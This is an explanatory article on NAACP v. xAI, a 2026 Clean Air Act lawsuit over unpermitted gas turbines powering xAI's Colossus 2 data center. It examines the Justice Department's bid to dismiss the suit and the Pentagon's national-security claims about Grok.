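# National security as a legal argument against environmental enforcement on AI data centers

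## What is the lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines about?

*NAACP v. xAI* is a federal lawsuit in Mississippi over the gas turbines that power an AI data center. The NAACP, a US civil rights organization, and its Mississippi State Conference filed it on April 14, 2026. They sued Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and its subsidiary MZX Tech, which owns the site. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), the NAACP accuses the companies of building and running a power plant without the permits and pollution controls required by the Clean Air Act, the main US federal law on air pollution.

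Two months later, the U.S. Department of Justice sided with the company. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), it asked the court for permission to join the case and then to dismiss it. It argued that the executive branch has the last word on enforcing federal law, and that the suit threatens "American national, economic, and energy security". Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the US Defense Department, backed the security claim in a sworn declaration. On October 19, 2026, Judge Debra M. Brown denied the government's request to dismiss the case. On October 30 she also denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, as Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Neither ruling requires xAI to turn off any turbines or pay any money.

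### The plant in Southaven

The turbines stand on Stanton Road in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of the Tennessee line. They power Colossus 2, the data center that runs Grok, about a mile away in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis. The permit rules at issue are Mississippi's, although people in Tennessee breathe the exhaust too. xAI is also building a third data center, Colossus 3, on the Mississippi side, 0.8 miles from the turbines.

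Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Earthjustice is an environmental law organization that represents the NAACP in the case, together with the Southern Environmental Law Center. The NAACP counts nine schools and at least ten church congregations within three miles. It also describes individual members, including a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise.

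The nurse matters legally because an organization can bring a suit like this only if at least one of its members could have sued alone. The NAACP must therefore identify real people whom the plant harms. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI argued in its motion to dismiss that the NAACP cannot sue on its members' behalf. In a separate case, a group of Southaven residents filed a class action over the noise in June 2026, the Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported.

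The plaintiffs say xAI built its own power plant to get electricity quickly. In its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the NAACP describes the turbines as a source of "fast power" for Colossus 2. xAI had already done much the same at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center, where, according to the NAACP, it had 16 turbines in August 2024 and 35 by the end of March 2025. xAI did not apply for a permit there until January 2025, and its application covered 15 turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The NAACP says that Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" the Colossus 1 approach.

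These claims all come from xAI's opponents, but the dates are consistent with them. MZX Tech acquired the Southaven land in July 2025. The first three turbines were on site by August 1, and the NAACP says 18 were powering the data center by November. MZX Tech applied for a permit for a permanent plant at the same address on August 22, 2025, and received it on March 11, 2026. That took more than six months, even though federal and state officials discussed a "rush" to finish the permit, according to emails quoted by the NAACP. By going ahead without a permit, xAI avoided a wait of roughly that length.

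Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines were exempt. In a two-paragraph reply on July 29, 2025, four days after Mayo wrote to it about the plan, the agency said the turbines were "mobile" because they would stay on flatbed trailers and "temporary" because they would leave within twelve months. The NAACP argues that the state had no power to grant such an exemption.

### How many turbines are there?

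The number of turbines kept growing during the legal dispute, so published counts differ by date. Aerial photographs showed 18 turbines on October 31, 2025. The complaint of April 14, 2026 concerns 27 turbines, which xAI and MZX Tech installed between August and December 2025. When the NAACP filed its brief on May 6, it had a satellite photograph from April 14 showing 33.

Even that count was out of date. The state regulator told a reporter that there were 46 turbines, 19 of them added between March 25 and May 2 (Rozier, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*). On May 12, Taft (2026) reported the same total in *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*, citing emails between the regulator and Trinity Consultants, an engineering consultancy. On June 10, the NAACP raised the figure in its complaint to 57 or more, according to Kanu and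 Wittenberg (2026) in *Musk’s xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says*. Six days later, its lawyers put the figure at 59 in Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*.

Of the later figures, 46 is the most reliable because it comes from the regulator, while 57 and 59 are the plaintiffs' own counts.

These numbers exclude the 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi approved in March 2026. Those turbines are different makes and models from the original 27, and their planned capacity is 1,200 megawatts, compared with 495 for the original group. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed the permit, and the state permit board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10, as Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. That decision does not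 settle the lawsuit. The NAACP says that the permit covers none of the 27 turbines in its complaint, and it cites a Mississippi rule that a later permit does not excuse anyone from liability for building in violation of the law.

### Who enforces the Clean Air Act?

Under the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on how much of certain common pollutants the air may contain. These include ozone, fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which are a main cause of smog. Each state then writes a state implementation plan, its own set of rules for meeting those limits. The plan must be at least as strict as the federal template. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it, which is why a Mississippi permit rule can be the subject of a federal case.

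The broadest of the three relevant sets of requirements is in Mississippi's plan. It requires a construction permit before anyone builds a new stationary source of these pollutants, large or small, unless the source is on a list of fifteen exemptions. The list includes recreational heaters and "mobile sources", but according to the NAACP it does not exempt equipment just for being temporary.

Large sources must also comply with a federal program called prevention of significant deterioration, or PSD. It applies in areas that officially meet the national air standards, and it covers any plant with the potential to emit 250 tons or more a year of a regulated pollutant. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Before building, the owner must show through air modeling that the plant will not push pollution in the surrounding air past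 the limits. The permit must also limit emissions to what the best available control technology can achieve. Regulators set that limit case by case, weighing cost and energy needs against the cut in pollution. PSD applies in DeSoto County, where Southaven lies, because the county officially meets the standards, though the NAACP says local monitors have shown ozone above the federal limit for several years.

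The remaining rules deal with hazardous air pollutants, about 190 listed substances that can harm people even in very small amounts. A plant is a major source if it can emit 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons of all of them combined. Gas turbines emit formaldehyde, which is on the list. Operators of the stationary turbines that these rules cover must keep formaldehyde below a set limit, test their emissions, monitor operations continuously and report the results.

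If a company violates these requirements, the EPA or the state can take it to court. Congress also allowed ordinary people to sue when neither government acts, through what is called a citizen suit. The plaintiff must first notify the alleged violator, the state and the EPA, and then wait 60 days. If the EPA or the state has by then sued over the same violation and is pursuing the case diligently, the citizen suit cannot begin. Lawyers call this the diligent prosecution bar. The waiting period does not apply to a claim that someone built a major plant without a PSD permit.

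The NAACP waited the 60 days anyway, sending its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) on February 13 and filing the suit on April 14. Its complaint says that neither government was pursuing its own court case. Mississippi's inaction is unsurprising, since the state had already told xAI that it didn't need a permit.

The Act allows the federal government to join a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time", and the Justice Department relied on those words in June. The department first filed in the name of the United States alone. By July 8 it had added the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, to fix what *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes as an apparent mistake. The NAACP and the government disagree mainly about whether the right to join a case includes the right to end it.

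A court that finds a violation can order the company to comply and fine it for each day of the violation. The plaintiffs get none of this money, because civil penalties go solely to the US Treasury. The U.S. Department of Justice stresses this in its motion and argues that, since the money belongs to the United States, the President's officers should decide whether anyone asks for it.

### What does the NAACP want?

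In its complaint, the NAACP makes three claims, one under each set of rules. It says that xAI and MZX Tech built and ran the plant without the construction and operating permits that Mississippi's plan requires. It says that they built a major source without a PSD permit or the best available controls. It also says that they have broken the federal rules on formaldehyde by not meeting the limit and not testing, monitoring or reporting.

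It asks the court to:

- declare that the companies have violated the Clean Air Act and Mississippi's plan;
- bar them permanently from running the turbines except in compliance with the law;
- make them install and operate the best available control technology;
- make them remedy, mitigate and offset the harm to health and the environment;
- impose a civil penalty of up to $124,426 per day per violation;
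- award the NAACP its costs and lawyers' fees.

The lawsuit does not seek damages for the neighbors. On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case is undecided. That request is based on the two permit claims and leaves the formaldehyde claim for later. Earthjustice's list of developments in the case, which runs to October 30, includes no ruling on the request.

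The fine sounds large, so it is worth doing the sum. One violation that lasts a year comes to

$124,426 × 365 = $45,415,490,

or about $45.4 million. If a court counted each of the three claims as one violation and imposed the maximum on all of them for a full year, the total would be about $136 million.

The maximum fine is small compared with what xAI is spending. Reuters, in *NAACP sues Musk's xAI, alleging illegal operation of gas turbines* (2026), put the company's investment in a data center in Southaven at more than $20 billion. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, gave the court a similar figure for xAI's investment across the whole state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Neither figure is the cost of Colossus 2, which is in Tennessee, but both show the scale of xAI's spending. A year's maximum fine for one violation is less than a quarter of one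 percent of $20 billion. It is an even smaller share of the value of xAI's parent, SpaceX, which was worth more than $2 trillion in June, according to WGAU's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026).

If a court treated each turbine as a separate violation, the penalty for 27 turbines over a year could rise to about $1.2 billion. The NAACP has not framed its complaint that way, though, and a judge may set the penalty below the maximum of $124,426 per day for each violation.

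An order to stop the turbines could cost xAI more than any plausible fine. If Southaven supplies a large share of Colossus 2's electricity, a shutdown would idle much of an expensive building full of chips. The NAACP gives no figure for that share. The original 27 turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts, which the NAACP equates to the needs of 400,000 homes, and xAI appears to have added more than 500 megawatts between mid-March and mid-May. The government's security argument is also about a shutdown. The government complains that the NAACP wants to "shut off the power supply" for AI that the military uses, and a fine paid to the Treasury would not do that.

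The permanent order that the NAACP wants would let xAI run the turbines again once it had permits and pollution controls, and the permanent turbines already approved could eventually replace them. How long Colossus 2 would be short of power therefore depends partly on how fast xAI can build the plant it already has permission for. The government wants more than to keep the electricity on. It has asked the court to dismiss the whole suit with prejudice, which would prevent the NAACP from bringing it again and end its claims for fines and pollution controls.

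### Main steps in the case

The September and October entries draw on Stan's report, The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), and Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

- July 29, 2025: Mississippi's environmental regulator tells xAI that the turbines are exempt from permits.
- February 13, 2026: The NAACP gives notice that it intends to sue.
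- March 11, 2026: Mississippi issues a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the same site.
- April 14, 2026: The NAACP files its complaint.
- May 6, 2026: The NAACP asks for a preliminary injunction.
- June 15, 2026: The Justice Department moves to join the case and dismiss it; xAI files its own motion to dismiss.
- September 18, 2026: With no ruling yet, the government appeals to the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, which denies a stay.
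- October 19, 2026: Judge Brown lets the government join the case but not end it.
- By October 24, 2026: The Justice Department files a claim asking the court to declare that it can end the suit.
- October 30, 2026: Judge Brown refuses xAI's motion to dismiss.
- November 9–10, 2026: The state permit board hears the challenge to the permit for the 41 permanent turbines and upholds it.

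## Why does the Pentagon say it needs this data center?

Cameron Stanley signed his declaration on June 15, 2026, and the Justice Department attached it to the motion it filed that day. His central claim is that Grok's continued operation is "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley runs the office that sets the Pentagon's AI standards, so he should know how the armed forces use the model. The government's argument also depends on his being right about how xAI divides work among its data centers, and it is less clear how much he knows about that.

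The Justice Department told the court that it could dismiss the suit without reviewing these reasons, but a judge deciding whether to stop the turbines would have to weigh them.

### What Stanley swore

Stanley's first argument, as quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice, is that Grok is one of only four proprietary "state-of-the-art" models that can support national security work, and one of just three suited to mission-critical operations on the Pentagon's Secret and Top Secret networks. The Justice Department does not name the other models. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that xAI won a contract worth up to $200 million in a July 2025 round of Pentagon AI awards, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received awards too. Stanley's four models probably come from those four companies.

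On February 23, 2026, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model in the military's most sensitive systems. The Pentagon was also threatening Anthropic in a dispute over safeguards, and Axios noted that it might soon need a replacement for Claude. If Claude is one of Stanley's three models and the Pentagon stopped using it, losing Grok as well would leave only one. This possibility makes the claim stronger than the count alone suggests. But a court could not learn from the count how long the Pentagon would need to move a task from Grok to another model, or how much worse the other model would be at it.

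Stanley would presumably answer that the others cannot do the same job. The Pentagon uses a version called the Grok Gov Model, one of the "derivatives of" xAI's commercial products, according to Stanley as quoted by Common Dreams. He says it has features "found in no other frontier AI model", meaning no other leading-edge model. There is little public evidence of what those features are. One may be the "unique access" to real-time information from X, Musk's social network, that xAI has advertised for Pentagon users. If Stanley means that data feed, it is hard to see why xAI would need Colossus 2 at full power to supply it. He may well mean something else, possibly something classified, in which case the judge would have to take his word for it or hear evidence in private.

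In his most widely reported claim, Stanley says that Grok helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the US attack on Iran in early 2026. That is about one target every three minutes. Grok did this work inside the Maven Smart System, which Utility Dive describes as an AI-powered command-and-control platform. Stanley lists targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment among Grok's uses there. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) notes that he did not explain how operators used Grok during combat missions.

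It is hard to tell how much credit Grok deserves. Maven originally ran on Claude, according to Dawn's *Musk's Grok used to plot strikes against Iran, US govt reveals*, and xAI signed its agreement for classified systems only days before the strikes began, so Grok must either have taken over quickly or shared the work. Published accounts also differ on what Stanley credits. The Justice Department and Utility Dive attribute the result to Grok working through Maven, while Dawn attributes it to Maven. Stanley calls the strikes proof of "greatly increased operational efficiency" from the Grok Gov Model, but the published quotations include no figure for what the military could have done without it. C4ISRNET, Utility Dive and Dawn all took the number of targets from him, so their reports do not corroborate it.

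Stanley connects this to the lawsuit by saying that a shortage of energy or spare computing capacity ("reserve compute") could stop the Pentagon from deploying, refining and upgrading the Grok Gov Model. That, he says, would severely affect "many tools" that its military and civilian staff use. He also calls data center capacity "a long-term strategic tool", not merely commercial infrastructure. The Next Web's *The US government is defending xAI's polluting turbines* describes it as new for the government to label one company's private data center a strategic asset and go to court to keep it running.

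The NAACP's lawyers call the government's security concerns "vague", C4ISRNET reports. The word is a little unfair to the passage on Iran, which includes figures for both targets and hours, but it fits the connection between the turbines and the Pentagon's computers much better.

### Does Colossus 2 run the military's Grok?

AI companies use data centers to train models and to run them. Training a model means running thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers inside it. Using the finished model to answer questions is called inference. Losing a training site delays the next model, while losing an inference site can cut off people who are using the current one.

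In a sworn statement quoted by Utility Dive, Stanley said that xAI uses Colossus 2 "to train and upgrade" its Grok models, including the ones the Pentagon uses. He said that if the data center shut down for lack of power, xAI would lose capacity to develop "future, improved versions of Grok", and the Pentagon's ability to carry out its mission and keep pace with adversaries would "be impaired". He did not say when this would happen or how large the impairment would be.

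This harm is plausible, but it would happen more slowly than the Iran example suggests. Whatever Grok did during those 96 hours, it did as a finished model, which is in effect a very large file that can run on any suitable set of computers. Turning off the turbines would not erase the copies the Pentagon already uses.

We can only infer where those copies run. The military keeps its classified networks apart from the public internet, and software on them normally runs on computers that the government has approved for secret data. The Top Secret version of Grok therefore probably does not depend on an ordinary commercial data hall in Memphis. But it might still depend on the Memphis site, since Stanley's remark about strategic capacity refers specifically to inference, and xAI could have a secure area in one of its buildings.

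Suppose, though, that Colossus 2 does run the military's version. It is possible to estimate roughly how much electricity that would take. According to C4ISRNET, Stanley says that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. A token is a word or a piece of one, and two billion of them come to about 1.5 billion words. Latitude Media's *Can Musk and DOJ win a shortcut for behind-the-meter data center power* describes all of them as Grok tokens. C4ISRNET attributes them to Maven users, some of whom may be using other models. Counting every token as Grok's gives the highest figure:

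2,000,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 tokens per second.

For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers inside it. Assume a big model that uses one trillion parameters at a time. Assume also that each chip manages 100 trillion operations per second, about a tenth of the peak speed of a good AI chip from 2023. The military would then need

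23,000 × 2 trillion ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 460 chips.

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts. The original 27 turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts. This estimate rests on crude assumptions and leaves out other networks, and demand would rise sharply in a crisis. But even if the actual draw were ten times higher, this use of Grok would take less than 2 percent of the power from those turbines. xAI could probably keep it running through a severe power shortage by cutting off other customers first.

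### What has xAI told the courts?

xAI describes a much more sudden harm than Stanley does. In August 2026 it told the district court that without power from Southaven, Grok would "largely cease to function", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026). On October 12 it repeated the warning to the Fifth Circuit, this time writing that Grok would "effectively cease to function". It was supporting the government's request to pause the case.

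That brief also contains xAI's boldest statement about the military. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". xAI did not name the conflict. It cited declarations already filed in the district court, so the sentence is a lawyer's summary of existing evidence, not new testimony. The statement goes further than Stanley's example, which covers four days of strikes that had ended months earlier.

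xAI knows better than Stanley what runs at Southaven's end of the power line, and its claim is a serious one. It also has a great deal of money at stake: it told the Fifth Circuit that an injunction would cost it billions of dollars. And its claim need not conflict with the estimate above. The public version of Grok, with its hundreds of millions of users, could go down while a separate copy on a classified network carried on. For the turbines to be necessary to today's operations, xAI would have to show that the two versions depend on the same computers.

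The government's wording also became stronger between June and October. In June, the Justice Department wrote that the turbines power AI innovation that "supports" military operations. In its October complaint, it called that innovation "essential" to those operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). The complaint cites the same Stanley declaration as the June motion.

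### What other power and computing does xAI have?

Latitude Media reports that xAI brought in the turbines to supplement Colossus 2's connection to the public grid, but does not give the size of that connection. xAI's warnings imply that most of the data center would shut down without the turbines, which would happen if the grid carries little of the load. If the grid carries a large part of it, losing the turbines would only slow Colossus 2 down. The size of the grid connection is probably the most important number missing from the security argument, and xAI is best placed to provide it.

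Colossus 1 is a partial precedent for replacing turbines with grid power. Latitude Media reports that it started with an eight-megawatt grid connection and relied on turbines for the rest of its power. By late 2025, grid upgrades had delivered another 150 megawatts, and xAI removed most of the temporary turbines. A similar upgrade would help Colossus 2 but could not replace the Southaven plant, because 150 megawatts is less than a third of what the original 27 turbines can generate.

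The main replacement is the permanent gas plant that Mississippi approved in March. xAI has agreed with the state to remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027, according to Benzinga. In October it told the Fifth Circuit that it had already removed "nearly a dozen". The security argument is therefore that xAI needs the temporary turbines, or something like them, only until the permanent ones are ready. As of late October 2026, the gap between a court order and the new plant would be about nine months at most, if construction stays on schedule.

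During those months xAI could also move work to other computers, since it evidently has some that it does not need for Grok. Morales (2026) reported in *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI* that the company rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic. xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as well as Grok.

xAI mentioned those rivals to show how many people a shutdown would hurt. But the same fact weakens the claim that Grok has no computing power to spare. A company that sells capacity to its competitors could, in principle, take some of it back for the Pentagon. Whether it could do so quickly depends on its contracts with them, and on whether the chips suit the work. Stanley's worry about "reserve compute" would be easier to credit if xAI were holding capacity in reserve.

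The rented capacity also helps the government in one way, because if Claude and Gemini are on Stanley's list of four models, a power cut at Southaven might affect three of the four at once. But in the passages that the Justice Department and the press have quoted, Stanley's argument is only about Grok. Anthropic and Google would have to provide evidence of how much they rely on xAI's buildings, and both presumably have other computers.

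### How much does the government use Grok?

Outside the declaration, there is good evidence that the Pentagon has access to Grok but much less evidence that it depends on Grok. A defense official confirmed the agreement on classified systems to Axios. The 2025 contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million, but that does not show how much it spent. The Next Web reported in June that "questions over Grok's slow federal uptake" had come up just before SpaceX's stock market debut. This is only weak evidence against Stanley, because a few military systems could use Grok heavily even if civilian agencies were slow to adopt it.

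The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has since made Grok more widely available. It announced that it was adding Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its general AI service for staff. More than 1.7 million people had joined GenAI.mil in the nine months since its launch, but they joined before Grok was added, so the figure doesn't measure Grok's popularity. The examples in the announcement include market research and supply chain management. The department described Grok as "another" top-tier tool, which suggests that it doesn't consider Grok irreplaceable.

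In March 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, questioned the Pentagon's decision to give Grok access to classified systems. She feared that weak safeguards in Grok could endanger troops and those systems. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), a release from her office, cites reports that several agencies, including the National Security Agency, had already raised concerns. Her letter does not contradict Stanley on how much the military uses the model, but if those reports are right, the Pentagon chose to rely on Grok over objections from inside the government.

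### The warning about single vendors

The Justice Department cites a presidential national security memorandum, NSPM-11, to show that dismissing the suit fits federal policy. President Trump issued it on June 5, 2026, ten days before the motion. The passage the department quotes criticizes earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI and for fostering "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

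The quotation is hard to reconcile with Stanley's declaration, in which he says that a power shortage at one company's data center would impair the Pentagon's ability to do its job. If he is right, the Pentagon has the kind of dependence that the memorandum warns against. If it has avoided that dependence, with two other models ready for classified work, then a slowdown at xAI would harm it less.

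The government can reasonably reply that a policy of using several vendors works only if each of them stays in business and keeps its models up to date. Losing Grok would push the Pentagon toward the remaining companies, which matters because only three models are cleared for secret work. This is a reason to keep xAI as a competitive supplier, but xAI could remain one even if Colossus 2 were short of power for some months. To justify a need for these turbines, the government would have to show how far Grok would fall behind in that time and what the Pentagon would be unable to do as a result.

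## Can the Justice Department end a private pollution suit it objects to?

On October 19, 2026, Judge Brown let the Justice Department join the NAACP's suit but ruled that it could not end the suit. No higher court has yet decided the question. Her decision did not depend on how badly the Pentagon needs Colossus 2, which the department had not asked her to weigh. The department's June motion rests on a claim about who controls a citizen suit. If that claim is right, the government can end such a suit whether or not the military needs the electricity.

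Before this case, the United States had never joined a citizen suit against a private defendant and argued that the court must dismiss it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, also calls the argument "novel". The department had no earlier case directly on point, so it built the argument from court rules and decisions on other legal questions.

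### How does joining a case become ending it?

The government gave some warning. Shortly before a status conference on May 13, it told the court that it was considering whether to join the case or file its views as an outsider, and Judge Brown gave it until June 15 to act. The argument that the U.S. Department of Justice filed that day has four steps:

1. The United States may join the case. The Clean Air Act gives it a right to intervene in any citizen suit, and under Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure a judge must admit anyone with an unconditional right of that kind.
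2. Once it has joined, it has the status of an original party, with all the rights that go with fully litigating a case.
3. Those rights include dropping the case. Under Rule 41, a plaintiff has an "absolute right" to do so until the defendant files an answer to the complaint or asks for judgment without a trial. xAI had done neither.
4. If the government and the NAACP disagree about whether the case should go on, the government prevails, because Congress made the EPA and the states the main enforcers of the Act and gave citizens a supporting role.

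Joining the suit was easier for the Justice Department than ending it would be. The Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA's administrator, which is presumably why the department added Lee Zeldin to its motion in July.

Dropping the case is harder, because Rule 41 ordinarily lets plaintiffs drop only their own claims. If two neighbors sue a factory and one withdraws, the other's case continues. The government joined as a plaintiff but made no claim of its own against xAI. It wanted to permanently withdraw the NAACP's claims, so its argument depends on the idea that the government outranks its fellow plaintiff.

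To claim this power, the department relies on protections that Congress wrote into the Act. Besides giving 60 days' notice, citizens must send the EPA a copy of every complaint, and the government may review a settlement before a judge approves it. The department reads these rules as proof that Congress wanted the government to control citizen suits, but they are equally consistent with Congress expecting it to take part without controlling them. The government would have much less need for a right to comment on settlements if it could end any suit by objecting.

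Some of the department's own quotations also suggest that it cannot veto a citizen suit. In a footnote from 2000, the Supreme Court noted that an administration opposed to a citizen suit may intervene and bring its views "to the attention of the court". A passage from a 1985 debate in Congress describes the government telling a judge that a ruling would conflict with its enforcement program. In both, the government is trying to persuade a judge, which it would not need to do if it had a veto.

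A Senate committee report from 1970, the year Congress created these suits, helps the department more. The committee expected that a court might consider a citizen suit "against the background of the agency action" and dismiss it, even though the agency had not begun proceedings. But the committee left that decision to the court. The department supports its stronger claim, that the government decides alone, by quoting a 2024 dissent in which Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit wrote that the Act "authorizes citizen suits only with the consent of governing authorities". Her view is not the law, but seven of her colleagues joined the dissent, so it could matter a good deal in an appeal.

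### What do the three Supreme Court cases show?

The department leans most heavily on *Gwaltney*, *Heckler* and *Polansky*. None of them concerned the Clean Air Act.

*Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987) was a citizen suit against a Virginia meatpacker that had discharged more pollution into a river than its permit allowed. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act did not let citizens sue over violations that were wholly in the past. (In 1990, Congress relaxed that rule for the Clean Air Act, so citizens can now sue over past violations of it if the polluter has repeated them.) The Court said citizen suits should supplement government enforcement rather than replace it. It gave the example of the EPA issuing a violator a compliance order and agreeing not to seek penalties. If citizens could later sue for those penalties, the Court reasoned, they would curtail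 the agency's discretion to act in the public interest.

The department quotes the Court's example and says that the NAACP, too, wants relief that the government has chosen to forgo, but the quotation omits what the company gives in return. In the example, the EPA gives up the penalties on condition that the company take some extreme corrective action, such as installing expensive equipment that the law would not otherwise require. The public gets cleaner water in exchange for the fine, and a later citizen suit would discourage companies from making such deals. There is no such deal to protect in Southaven, because the EPA has brought no enforcement case and the department mentions no concession from xAI.

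Its lower-court cases have the same weakness. In each, a government agency had acted on the pollution, and the judges did not want private plaintiffs to undo that work or add to it. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit ended a citizen suit against the city of Dallas after the EPA had brought about compliance. In 2004 the Sixth Circuit ruled against neighbors of a steel company who wanted stricter terms than the EPA had obtained. In 1990 the Eighth Circuit let an EPA settlement override claims that citizens had filed earlier.

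The department argues that the difference strengthens its case. It says the NAACP's suit intrudes more than the one imagined in *Gwaltney* because the government here thinks no penalty or injunction would serve the public. This is consistent, but *Gwaltney* warned about private suits undermining the government's enforcement, and the department uses that warning to protect a decision not to enforce at all.

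A sentence in *Gwaltney* might also seem to support the NAACP's side, because it describes citizen suits as proper if the authorities "fail to exercise their enforcement responsibility". The department answers that it has not failed, since it considered the matter and decided against enforcement. It says that allowing the suit because the government declined to act "gets things backwards". On this reading it is hard to see when an agency would ever fail, because plaintiffs must notify the EPA, and the agency could nearly always say that it had considered the case and decided not to enforce. Legal experts interviewed for E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights* think the department itself has the system backwards.

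The department uses *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) to keep the judge from examining its reasons. In that case, death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for lethal injections. The agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts generally should not review such refusals, because agencies are better placed than judges to weigh their own resources and priorities.

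But the prisoners in *Heckler* wanted to force an agency to act, while the NAACP wants nothing from the EPA. It has its own lawyers, and its suit doesn't divert federal inspectors from other cases. Part of the reasoning in *Heckler* still applies, because a private suit can clash with the government's wider policies even when it uses no government resources. That may be a reason for Congress to give the government a veto, but it isn't evidence that Congress did so. The justices in *Heckler* also did not decide whether someone else may sue when an agency chooses not to act.

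*United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) is the department's best case, because the government joined a private lawsuit and ended it over the plaintiff's objection. Jesse Polansky, a doctor, accused a company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue in the government's name over fraud against the United States and keep a share of any money recovered. The government stayed out at first, but years later it joined and asked for the case to be dismissed. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the government could have the case dismissed. The department relies on a footnote in that decision to argue that the judge "has no adjudicatory role" where Rule 41 entitles someone to a dismissal.

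The NAACP replied in July that *Polansky* rests on a different law with materially different wording, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. This is probably the most damaging reply to the statutory argument. The False Claims Act says the government may dismiss a suit despite the objections of the person who began it, and the Clean Air Act has no such provision. In a footnote explaining why the Fifth Circuit found the False Claims Act constitutional, the department concedes that the act "expressly retains" the government's power to take over a suit, including the power to dismiss it. That concession weakens the department's statutory argument. Congress added the dismissal provision to the False Claims Act in 1986 but did not copy it when it revised the Clean Air Act's citizen suits four years later.

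The power the department finds implied in the Clean Air Act would also be stronger than the one written into the False Claims Act. Under the False Claims Act, the government must notify the private plaintiff of its motion to dismiss, and the court must offer the plaintiff a hearing. The department says it makes no difference whether the NAACP objects. It would be strange for Congress to put conditions on an explicit power to end suits brought in the government's name, but to imply a less restricted power to end suits that citizens bring in their own names.

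### What does national security add to the argument?

The national security argument adds nothing of legal importance to the motion to dismiss, because under the department's theory Judge Brown had to establish only that the United States objected to the suit. To explain its objection, the department cites Stanley's declaration, two executive orders from January 2025 on energy and AI, an EPA initiative that supports AI, and Mississippi's opposition to the case. It then tells the court that these reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case".

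This makes the claimed power far wider than the Pentagon's interest in Grok. The same four steps that work for xAI would let a future administration end a suit against a cement plant because it wanted cheaper cement. They would also work if the administration's real reason were that the plant's owner was a friend, because the court could not review the reason. Beveridge & Diamond also read the argument broadly, as allowing the government to end a case that conflicted with federal priorities, a state regulator's judgment, national security or the public interest. Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, put it in general terms too, saying in a statement quoted by E&E News that final responsibility for enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch, "not private interest groups".

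The department could have argued more narrowly that courts should dismiss a citizen suit when it would endanger national security. That rule would not have affected most citizen suits. Unlike the department's broader argument, it would have required Judge Brown to examine the evidence, including how much power Colossus 2 gets from the grid and whether the military's copy of Grok runs there.

The Justice Department may have attached a sworn declaration from the Pentagon because it thought judges would more readily accept an unfamiliar power if its first use looked important. The declaration could also help later, when the court considers whether to stop the turbines, but neither purpose makes it part of the legal case for dismissal.

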